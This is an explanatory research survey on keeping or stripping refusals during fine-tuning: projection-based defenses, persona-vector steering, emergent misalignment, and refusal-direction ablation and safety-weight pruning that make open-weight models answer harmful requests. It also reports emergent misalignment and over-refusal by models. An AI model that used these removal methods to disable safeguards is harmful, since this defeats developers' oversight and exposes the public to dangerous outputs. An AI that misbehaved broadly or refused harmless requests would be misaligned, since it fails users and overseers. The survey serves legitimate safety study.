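Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace on sets of 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The tasks were SST-2 (deciding whether a film review is positive), AG News (sorting news stories by topic) and GSM8K. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Unsafe" is the percentage of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged, and "accuracy" is the percentage of test items the model got right.

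| Method | SST-2 unsafe | SST-2 accuracy | AG News unsafe | AG News accuracy | GSM8K unsafe | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4 | 28.9 | 2.4 | 64.7 | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Plain LoRA | 48.0 | 94.5 | 17.6 | 84.3 | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.2 | 89.2 | 5.6 | 81.2 | 36.0 | 23.6 |
| AsFT | 6.0 | 93.3 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 14.4 | 26.0 |
| GuardSpace | 1.2 | 95.6 | 2.4 | 85.6 | 3.6 | 28.0 |

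GuardSpace kept the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning and was the most accurate of the methods in the table on every task. Results on GSM8K were similar for two other models, with unsafe answers falling from 30.0% with plain LoRA to 3.2% on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, and from 50.0% to 2.8% on Gemma-2-9B-IT. On Gemma, mixing in safety examples was just as safe and more accurate (76.2%, versus 70.2% for GuardSpace).

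The large differences in the table depend on a tenth of the training data being harmful. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on GSM8K alone, plain LoRA raised unsafe answers only from 2.4% to 8.8%, while GuardSpace held them to 2.8% and AsFT to 2.4%. Safe LoRA's safety and accuracy scores were identical to plain LoRA's, which suggests that its projection changed nothing. GuardSpace's advantage over plain LoRA in this test was therefore about 6 percentage points, compared with 52 when the harmful data was included.

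Most of GuardSpace's protection comes from the projector. When Zhang and colleagues kept the projector but started from an ordinary adapter, unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 5.2%. When they kept the special starting point but removed the projector, unsafe answers rose to 52.0%, nearly as high as with plain LoRA. So freezing the pieces of W that matter most for refusals does little if the adapter can still change the layer's output on harmful prompts.

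### Changing the coordinates of the weights

A more direct approach is to find the individual weights that matter most for refusals and freeze them. Kim and colleagues argue that individual weights are the wrong units to freeze, because the information behind a refusal is spread across many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates suited to safety, then chooses what to freeze.

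The method starts from harmful prompts paired with refusals. Decomposing the vectors that enter a layer on these examples gives a full set of perpendicular directions, the columns of U, ranked by size. The developer then stores

W̃ = WU

in place of W. Since W = W̃Uᵀ, nothing about the model has changed, but each column of W̃ now controls the layer's response to one of the ranked directions. Next, the developer measures how sensitive the loss on the refusal examples is to each entry of W̃, freezes the most sensitive 10% in each layer, and trains the rest. GuardSpace blocks every change along the directions that harmful prompts use. WSR-Tune permits most of those changes, which leaves more room for the new task.

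The following table compares WSR-Tune with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Attack success is an average over plain requests and three kinds of disguised request.

| Model and task | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 20.8 | 6.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, GSM8K | 10.0 | 1.4 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
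| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 8.7 | 6.4 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 9.3 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 3.6 | 2.7 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 5.4 | 5.0 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

Attack success fell on all six models, though only slightly on the last two. The comparison omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the safety loss WSR-Tune prevented.

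The evidence that the new coordinates matter is mixed. In a preliminary test on another version of Llama-2-7B, attack success was 34.0% after freezing 10% of the original weights and 14.7% after freezing 10% in the new coordinates. But on Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most sensitive weights in the original coordinates had already cut attack success from 20.8% to 9.2%, with accuracy of 40.4%. Changing coordinates reduced attack success further to 6.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so most of the benefit on that model came from choosing what to freeze by its effect on refusals. In support of the new coordinates, freezing only 1% of the entries worked about as well as freezing 10%, as one would expect if the coordinates concentrate what refusals depend on. But Kim and colleagues cite evidence that safety overlaps heavily with general learning and has no separate subspace.

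These tests all involve one round of fine-tuning. An organization might adapt the same model to medicine, then law, then programming, and small losses of safety could add up. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes estimating a safety subspace from refusal examples and keeping each round of training mostly perpendicular to it. The subspace is estimated again after each round because the important directions may move as the weights change. If refusals still drop below a threshold, a short round of safety training restores them.

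Updating the subspace is a sensible idea, but the results Guo and colleagues published are hard to rely on. According to their appendix, every run ended above a safety threshold of 86.83, yet the average reported for those runs is 85.2. They also use the same starting value, 91.4, for two different safety scores.

### Limiting traits that training would instill

Fine-tuning can also add unwanted behavior, such as *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with whatever they say) or *hallucination* (stating invented facts). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for such traits in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated process can extract a persona vector from a written description of the trait, using the same difference of averages used to find the altruism direction in Qwen.

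Subtracting a persona vector v while the model runs suppresses the trait. *Preventative steering* does something less obvious and adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning:

h′ = h + cv

Here h is an activation and c sets the strength of the added vector. If the training examples would push the model toward sycophancy, a vector that already makes the model sycophantic reduces how much the weights change to produce that trait. The developer removes the vector after training, and the sycophancy should largely disappear with it.

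Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested preventative steering while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Learning to state new facts might make a model more likely to state invented ones, since neither appears in what it learned before. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination. With enough preventative steering to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the vector after training, strongly enough to have the same effect on hallucination, left accuracy at only 37% and also damaged general knowledge.

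*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering by projecting the directions of unwanted concepts out of the activations during training. Later layers never receive those components, so the model can't reduce its training loss by using them. With both methods, the finished model is meant to behave well without any intervention. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares both with a newer approach to the same problem.

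Persona vectors can affect refusals as well as the trait they are named for. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination, with and without the hallucination vector. Without it, attack success on HarmBench was 61.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 72.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 91.2% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At the strongest setting, the vector reduced these figures to 22.0%, 4.4% and 6.3%. It changed hallucination less, and all three models still scored at least 70% for that trait.

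In that case the side effect was welcome. With the sycophancy vector, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but the share of unsafe XSTest requests that Llama answered fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences this small may be due to chance. MMLU scores hardly changed in any of these tests, even where refusals changed a lot.

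A more selective approach targets *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) produced this effect in *BLOCK-EM* by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give wrong financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts rose from 0% to 40%.

They then looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set, each with its own direction. They kept 20 features that caused misaligned answers when the original model was pushed along them and reduced those answers when the misaligned model was pushed the other way. They then trained the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than it did in the original.

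A strong penalty reduced misaligned answers to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized layer kept misalignment at about 3% without the extra incoherence. On average across six kinds of bad advice, a milder penalty removed 93% of the misalignment and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on.

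The misalignment returned when training continued for more passes through the data, even with a strong penalty and the later layers frozen. Penalizing a fixed list of directions had blocked the easiest way for training to produce the behavior, but longer training produced it in other ways. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search and found new features at the same layer that could now control the misalignment, and adding these to the penalty kept it lower.

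### Applying a direction with either sign

The test that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used to select features works because the same direction can cause or suppress a behavior, as is true of trait vectors in general. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) notes that in the usual steering formula, the coefficient sets both the strength of the effect and whether the trait increases or decreases. A vector that makes a model less sycophantic with a negative coefficient makes it more sycophantic with a positive one. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that a single direction drives emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models, and that they could induce the behavior by transplanting that direction into another model.

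Perin and colleagues acknowledge that LoX can also weaken alignment if α is negative. They argue that this is of little use to an attacker, because anyone who can compute ΔW_align must already have the unaligned base model.

### Who controls the training

Most of these methods assume that the person doing the fine-tuning wants to keep the safeguard. This is reasonable for a hospital or a software company that wants a specialized model and would be embarrassed by a dangerous answer. Such a user can mix in safety examples, freeze weights or install a projector.

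The methods can also work without the user's cooperation if a company keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the data, which may contain harmful examples, and the company runs the training with the constraints it chooses. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, study safeguards for this arrangement and point out that a customer could end up with a broadly misaligned model without the problem being obvious from the data. In GuardSpace's most relevant test, harmful examples made up 20% of the GSM8K training set, and 60.0% of answers were unsafe after plain LoRA, compared with 2.4% after GuardSpace.

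With an open-weight model, the user controls the whole fine-tuning procedure. LoX is the only one of these methods that a developer can apply before release, and its uneven results on harmful training data suggest that it offers limited protection against deliberate removal of the model's safeguards. The others work only if the user runs them. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave out GuardSpace's projector, and in Zhang and colleagues' test, leaving it out raised unsafe answers from 3.6% to 52.0%.

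## Why can the same methods remove refusals?

Projection works the same way whether the chosen directions encode arithmetic, flattery or refusals. Anyone who can use it to protect a behavior can therefore also use it to remove that behavior while protecting the model's other abilities. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, and experiments on real models have produced much the same pattern.

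### A worked example

Suppose a model's activation vector has only three entries, and that on some request

h = (2, 1, 0)

Let the direction u = (1, 0, 0) carry the model's ability, and let s = (0.6, 0.8, 0) carry its safety. Both have length one. The amount of each quality is the extent of h along its direction:

ability = h·u = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 2

safety = h·s = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2

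Suppose a round of fine-tuning would change h by d = (0.5, −1, 0.3). This update has a component of 0.5 along u and 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.5 along s, so ability would rise to 2.5 and safety would fall to 1.5.

A developer who wants to hold ability fixed subtracts the part of d that lies along u:

d − 0.5u = (0, −1, 0.3)

Ability then stays at 2, but safety falls by 0.8, to 1.2. To hold safety fixed, the developer subtracts the part of d along s instead. That part is −0.5s, so subtracting it means adding 0.5s:

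d + 0.5s = (0.8, −0.6, 0.3)

Safety now stays at 2 and ability rises to 2.8. To hold both fixed, the developer has to remove the whole component that lies in the plane containing u and s. That plane consists of all vectors whose last entry is zero, so only (0, 0, 0.3) is left.

| What the developer protects | Change to h | Ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.5, −1, 0.3) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
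| Ability | (0, −1, 0.3) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Safety | (0.8, −0.6, 0.3) | 2.8 | 2 |
| Both | (0, 0, 0.3) | 2 | 2 |

The proposed update and the formula are the same in every case, so the outcome depends on what is protected. Protecting only ability left the model less safe than protecting nothing, because u and s overlap (u·s = 0.6). The part of d that improved ability also added 0.3 to safety, and the projection removed that part. A developer could protect only ability by accident if the reference set contains no refusals, and someone who wants a capable model that doesn't refuse could do it deliberately.

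Protecting both qualities is safe, but here it removes every part of the update that affects either one. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so more of an update would remain. Protecting more still has a drawback, as Niu and colleagues found when a larger reference set preserved ability better but weakened their safety training.

### A single direction for refusals

The example assumes that somebody knows s. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and in every model they found one direction that largely controlled refusals. When they removed it from the activations, the model answered most harmful requests. When they added it, the model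 refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The two tests support each other. Removing a direction could stop refusals just by damaging something they need, such as the ability to understand the request, but such damage would not explain why adding the same direction makes a model refuse a question about yoga.

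Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether an answer was harmful. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of harmful requests refused from 95% to 1%, while the share of answers judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. The 1% and 15% figures differ because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B agreed to help and then explained that there is none.

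This deletion, called *refusal ablation*, is a projection, so it can be built into the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues prove that editing the weights this way has exactly the same effect as editing the activations.

The 13 models mostly kept their general abilities. Their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on the GSM8K math problems fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. The small losses make sense if harmless requests produce little activity along the refusal direction, because deleting that activity would then change little.

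The edit's one consistent side effect was lower scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Many of the test's questions involve conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for a cover-up. Refusing a harmful request and correcting a false premise seem to depend partly on the same direction, much as u and s overlap in the example.

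Removing a single direction was enough to suppress most refusals of harmful requests, but that doesn't mean every refusal uses the same one. When Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) removed a safety direction from three models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their capabilities. Arditi and colleagues also caution that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

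### Uneven results on Llama-2

The edit worked much less reliably on Llama-2 when the model had its usual *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Llama-2's prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The original models were tested with their system prompts.

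| Model | Original | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

In an early version of the paper, Arditi and colleagues suspected that the wording of the prompts explained the difference. If so, an edited model would no longer refuse by default but would still follow an explicit instruction to avoid harm. For the final version, they tested this by giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models. Attack success fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B model. They then tried 12 system prompts. Attack success on the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with an average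 of 76.7% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points on Qwen 7B. Llama-2 appears to be more responsive to system prompts in general, but nobody has established why.

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the system prompt, so the results without it are a better guide to deliberate misuse. But the results with the system prompt show that Llama-2 still had another way to refuse after the direction was deleted. Even without a system prompt, the edited 13B and 70B models gave harmful answers to fewer than two-thirds of the requests.

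### Newer models

Later studies have found the effect in newer models, though its strength varies. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the direction from OLMo-3-7B, and refusals fell from 25% to zero. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) silenced an average of 88 neurons per model in ten models that accept both text and images, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, which lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points.

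The work on OLMo-3 also suggests why a model can lose its refusals and keep so much else. Ai2, OLMo-3's developer, publishes versions of the model from different stages of training, which let Reblitz-Richardson track how its internal directions developed. The directions that separate moral from neutral content had settled by the end of pre-training, and post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees but did not replace them. The refusal direction, however, mostly appeared during post-training. Its closest equivalent in the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction, where 1 means the two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

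In the finished OLMo-3 model, the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the moral directions. Deleting the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing but changed its score on moral judgments by only 0.02.

This explanation may not apply to every model. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusals in Llama-3.1-8B draw on moral content more broadly. It is also unclear how new the refusal direction is, because Arditi and colleagues report that the direction they found in chat models is already present in the corresponding base models.

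### Separating safety from ability

Refusing a request takes general ability as well as safety training. To refuse to help with a fraud, a model has to interpret the request, identify the fraud as a crime and write a suitable reply. Deleting everything that contributes to refusals could therefore badly damage the model's general abilities too. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of a model that contribute only to safety. They mainly tested Llama-2-7B-chat and report similar results for the 13B version.

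They examined the model's individual weights and its *ranks*, their name for the simple pieces that add up to a weight matrix, as in a singular value decomposition. They estimated how much each weight and each rank contributed to refusals of harmful requests and, separately, to answers to ordinary instructions.

Deleting the parts that mattered most for refusals badly damaged the model's other abilities. Removing just the top safety rank, out of 4,096, cut its average accuracy on six language tests from 0.58 to 0.38, and removing the highest-scoring individual weights cut it to about 0.35. Refusals disappeared too, but Wei and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the model had trouble writing grammatical text.

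The outcome was very different when they deleted only the part of safety that was separate from utility, their term for general ability. Accuracy stayed at 0.58, while attack success rose from about zero to 0.71 on plain harmful requests. It reached 0.91 when an attacker also manipulated how the model chose its words, and 0.97 when the attacker added specially designed text to the request. The deleted ranks made up at most about 2.5% of the total. When they deleted individual weights instead, removing less than 3% raised attack success close to 1 in all three settings, with accuracy still above 0.5.

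Something similar happens in the three-number example. Deleting everything along s turns h = (2, 1, 0) into (0.8, −0.6, 0), which brings safety to zero but also cuts ability from 2 to 0.8. Deleting only the part of s perpendicular to u, which points along (0, 1, 0), gives (2, 0, 0), so ability stays at 2 and safety falls only to 1.2. This more careful deletion leaves ability unchanged, but it also leaves the part of safety that overlaps with ability. That may be one reason why Llama-2 still refused 29% of plain requests after the more careful deletion.

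This comparison is the clearest evidence that the methods are dual-use. Wei and colleagues used the same model and tests in both cases, with the same aim for the deletion, but protected ability first in one of them. Without that step, the model no longer refused but could do much less, so it would be of little use to someone who wanted help with a difficult task. When they protected ability first, the model largely stopped refusing and kept its measured ability. The step that made the removal effective is also the one developers use to make their own edits safe. CrispEdit, for example, protects ability so that it can correct a fact without harming arithmetic.

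The evidence has some weaknesses. Wei and colleagues tried many settings and highlighted those that best combined attack success with accuracy, so their figures are best cases rather than typical results. They also counted any response without a recognizable refusal as a successful attack, so a garbled answer would count. None of the six accuracy tests requires a long written answer, which is where Ikram and colleagues found damage that other tests had missed.

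The 3% figure also gives the region's size without showing that its location is fixed. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Llama-2-7B-chat with ten different sets of harmful requests. Depending on the threshold, only 29–42% of the weights that appeared in any of the ten resulting regions appeared in all of them. When they excluded weights also needed for general ability, the figure fell to 17–24%.

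### Using the same calculation to keep refusals

A developer can also use this kind of separation to protect refusals. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce over-refusal, such as declining to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program), by finding a direction for mistaken refusals and deleting it. In Llama-2-7B-chat, this raised the share of harmless but harmful-sounding questions that the model answered from 14.8% to 100% on one test set. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 2.3% to 46.1%, because the directions for mistaken and correct refusals overlap.

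Wang and colleagues then subtracted the part of the mistaken-refusal direction that lay along the correct-refusal direction, and deleted only what remained. The model answered 65.6% of the harmless questions and 3.1% of the harmful ones. The effects on four other models were similar, though often smaller. Llama-2-70B-chat answered 30.5% of the harmless questions, up from 4.7%, with no loss of safety on harmful requests. Llama-3 8B answered 47.6%, up from 27.3%, but also answered slightly more harmful requests (6.1%, up from 3.1%). MMLU scores changed by less than one point in every model.

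This is the calculation that protected safety in the worked example, with a mistaken-refusal direction in place of the update d. Wei and colleagues did much the same calculation with the roles reversed, removing from the safety directions the parts that the model's abilities depended on. Wang and colleagues can also subtract only part of the overlap, which makes the model more willing to answer ambiguous requests. If they subtract none of it, their method becomes the deletion that made Llama-2 answer nearly half of the harmful requests.

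The separation also matters for defenders, because removing refusals in general is a poor way to reduce over-refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), deleting a general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones.

Wei and colleagues found another defensive use for their rankings. Deleting the parts of Llama-2 that contributed least to refusals made the model slightly harder to attack, while its accuracy stayed above 0.5. Deleting 10% of the weights at random made the model less safe and lowered its accuracy to below 0.5. Someone with a ranking of weights by their importance to safety can therefore weaken a model's safety by deleting the most important weights, or slightly strengthen it by deleting the least important.

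### Why freezing those weights doesn't protect them

Deleting a small set of weights can destroy refusals, so Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the same weights would preserve refusals during fine-tuning. They froze a share of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights, starting with those that mattered most for safety, and then fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate on plain harmful requests after fine-tuning.

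| Training examples | None frozen | 10% frozen | 19% frozen | 29% frozen | 48% frozen | 67% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Freezing helped when training was very brief. With 10 examples, freezing about two-thirds of the weights cut attack success from 0.53 to 0.23. With 100 examples, it cut attack success only from 0.94 to 0.89, and freezing up to 48% of the weights made no difference.

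Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. This is plausible because training can still change the inputs that frozen weights receive from earlier layers and how later layers use their outputs. Training can therefore change the model's answer without changing the weights that used to produce a refusal. Wei and colleagues did not check directly for such pathways. They froze only individual weights because they saw no easy way to freeze ranks.

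Other methods freeze larger parts of the model. Kim and colleagues, who cite this negative result, also describe a method that freezes middle layers important for safety and trains the rest of the model. However, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes later freezing methods as effective at maintaining basic safety but limiting how well the model adapts to its new task.

The same algebra can be used to protect refusals or remove them, but removing them is easier in practice. A deletion can succeed by breaking one thing refusals depend on, but a developer who wants refusals to last has to guard against every change that could stop them, including changes to parts of the model that previously had no obvious role in safety.

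## Is safety really held in a separate subspace?

Several of the defenses described above depend on safety lying in particular directions in a model. Safe LoRA and AsFT, for example, estimate those directions from the difference between an aligned model and its base model. During fine-tuning, a developer could shield a subspace used only for safety without hurting the new task. But if safety shares its directions with everything else the model learns, shielding them would also block useful learning.

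Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, make the strongest case against a separate safety subspace. By their definition, training that changes safety should act mostly inside such a subspace, and training unrelated to safety should act mostly outside it. In four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they found no subspace that met this definition.

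### Keeping or removing part of an update

For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues decomposed the alignment difference ΔW_align and took its top k directions as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. From each update ΔW they kept only the part inside the candidate subspace:

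W = W_aligned + P_kΔW

If the subspace were specific to safety, projecting the updates onto it should retain much of the effect of the harmful training and little of the effect of the math training. For comparison, they projected the same updates onto k directions picked at random from the decomposition and onto the top k directions of a random matrix.

The share of each update's squared size that the projection kept grew in proportion to k and was the same for all three kinds of subspace, so neither update was concentrated in the alignment directions. But the part along the alignment directions affected behavior more than an equally large part along random ones. The table shows results for a quarter of the directions, with the random quarter taken from the same decomposition. Accuracy is the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, and harm is a second model's average score for answers to harmful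 requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Accuracy, aligned | Random quarter | Top quarter | Full update | Harm, aligned | Random quarter | Top quarter | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 | 16 | 21 | 36 | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 | 50 | 53 | 61 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 | 63 | 64 | 72 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
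| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 | 75 | 74 | 81 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 | 23 | 24 | 30 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these subspaces amplify useful and harmful learning alike. On this view, the top alignment directions are just the ones that affect the model's behavior most. The two smallest models fit this view well, but in the three larger ones, the alignment directions mattered more for harm than for accuracy. On Llama-2 7B, the top quarter produced 36% of the full rise in harm, compared with 10% for the random quarter. For accuracy, the top quarter produced 40% of the full gain, compared with 30% for the random quarter. The accuracy gains are small and rounded, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the alignment difference holds some information about safety, mixed with a lot of other learning.

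The second experiment is closer to what a defense would have to do. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then tried to filter the harm out of the update by removing the part inside the alignment subspace. As they removed more directions, accuracy and harm fell together. Removing alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harm fell at a similar rate in both cases.

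On Llama-2 7B, the full mixed update raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harm from 1.74 to 3.08. Keeping only half of the update's directions gave 25% accuracy and harm of 2.15, whether those directions were chosen using the alignment difference or a random matrix. The reduction in harm therefore came from making the update smaller, and knowing the alignment directions did not help. Neither loss of general ability nor over-refusal explains the pattern, because the two Qwen models checked for these effects had almost unchanged MMLU scores and refused only 3–6% of harmless XSTest requests.

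### Overlap between updates and between activations

The other two experiments compare subspaces directly. For two matrices, Ponkshe and colleagues took the smallest sets of top directions that account for a chosen share of each matrix's squared size. With these directions as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, which have k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d.

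Alignment training and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the closest pair in any layer of any model. The harmful update overlapped most with the math update. This may be because both started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings, while the companies' alignment training was a very different process. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when Ponkshe and colleagues did the safety training themselves, the safety update overlapped most with the math update and much less with the harmful one.

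The activation test ran 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the math prompts.

This last test could miss a difference between harmful and harmless prompts, because it mainly measures how activations spread out. Suppose activations from harmful prompts are scattered widely along one line, and those from harmless prompts along a parallel line slightly above it. The main direction of spread is the same for both sets, so the overlap is close to 1, even though height alone separates them perfectly. Researchers usually find a refusal direction by subtracting one set's average activation from the other's, which captures this kind of offset.

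*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), whose method is unrelated to the similarly named SafeAnchor, measured where activations lie instead of how they spread. At a model's last layer, the average squared distance from the activation of a single harmful example was about 2.5 for unseen malicious prompts and about 6.8 for harmless ones. Harmful prompts can thus occupy a recognizable region even if their activations spread along the same directions as those of other prompts.

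Ponkshe and colleagues make a similarly limited claim. They accept that researchers can find directions in a given model that strongly control refusals, but deny that these form a stable, safety-only subspace that a developer could edit in isolation. They also tested only linear subspaces. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety directions become easy to separate once a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as individual features. If so, some of the entanglement comes from the coordinates researchers use to represent activations.

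Li and colleagues found independent evidence of instability when they repeatedly searched Llama-2 for important weights and got regions that only partly matched. Searches for whole neurons had the same problem. Across four models, 48–62% of the neurons found in at least one of ten searches were found in all ten, and this fell to 14–19% after excluding neurons that are also necessary for general ability. They also could not reproduce a finding, made with another method, that safety depends on a particular block of middle layers.

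These figures are low for a method that is supposed to locate a fixed region, but they are far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would share almost no weights, whereas ten searches for the top 1% of safety weights in Llama-2 shared 29%. The searches seem to find a stable core of weights, along with others that vary with the examples used. Li and colleagues call their results a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, and say the methods may still work in particular settings.

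### How many directions does refusal have?

The single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is the best evidence that at least one part of safety is compact. Later researchers have found more such directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) trained directions for their effect on refusals, instead of computing them from average activations, and penalized any change to the model's answers to harmless requests.

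They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are perpendicular and no λ is negative. In two dimensions, for example, this is a quarter of the plane. The λ's cannot be negative because a negative one would push against refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions control refusals. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models.

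Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions from a model's activations, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between combine directions nonlinearly. They therefore proposed a stricter test, in which two directions are *representationally independent* if removing either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They found several directions that approximately passed this test and still affected refusals. Removing several together had more effect than removing one, as expected if each makes a separate contribution.

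Ablating refusal lowers TruthfulQA scores, but with their trained directions the drop was about 40% smaller on average across seven models. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 instead of to 52.8. An imprecise direction therefore caused part of the apparent overlap between refusing requests and correcting false beliefs, but some overlap remained.

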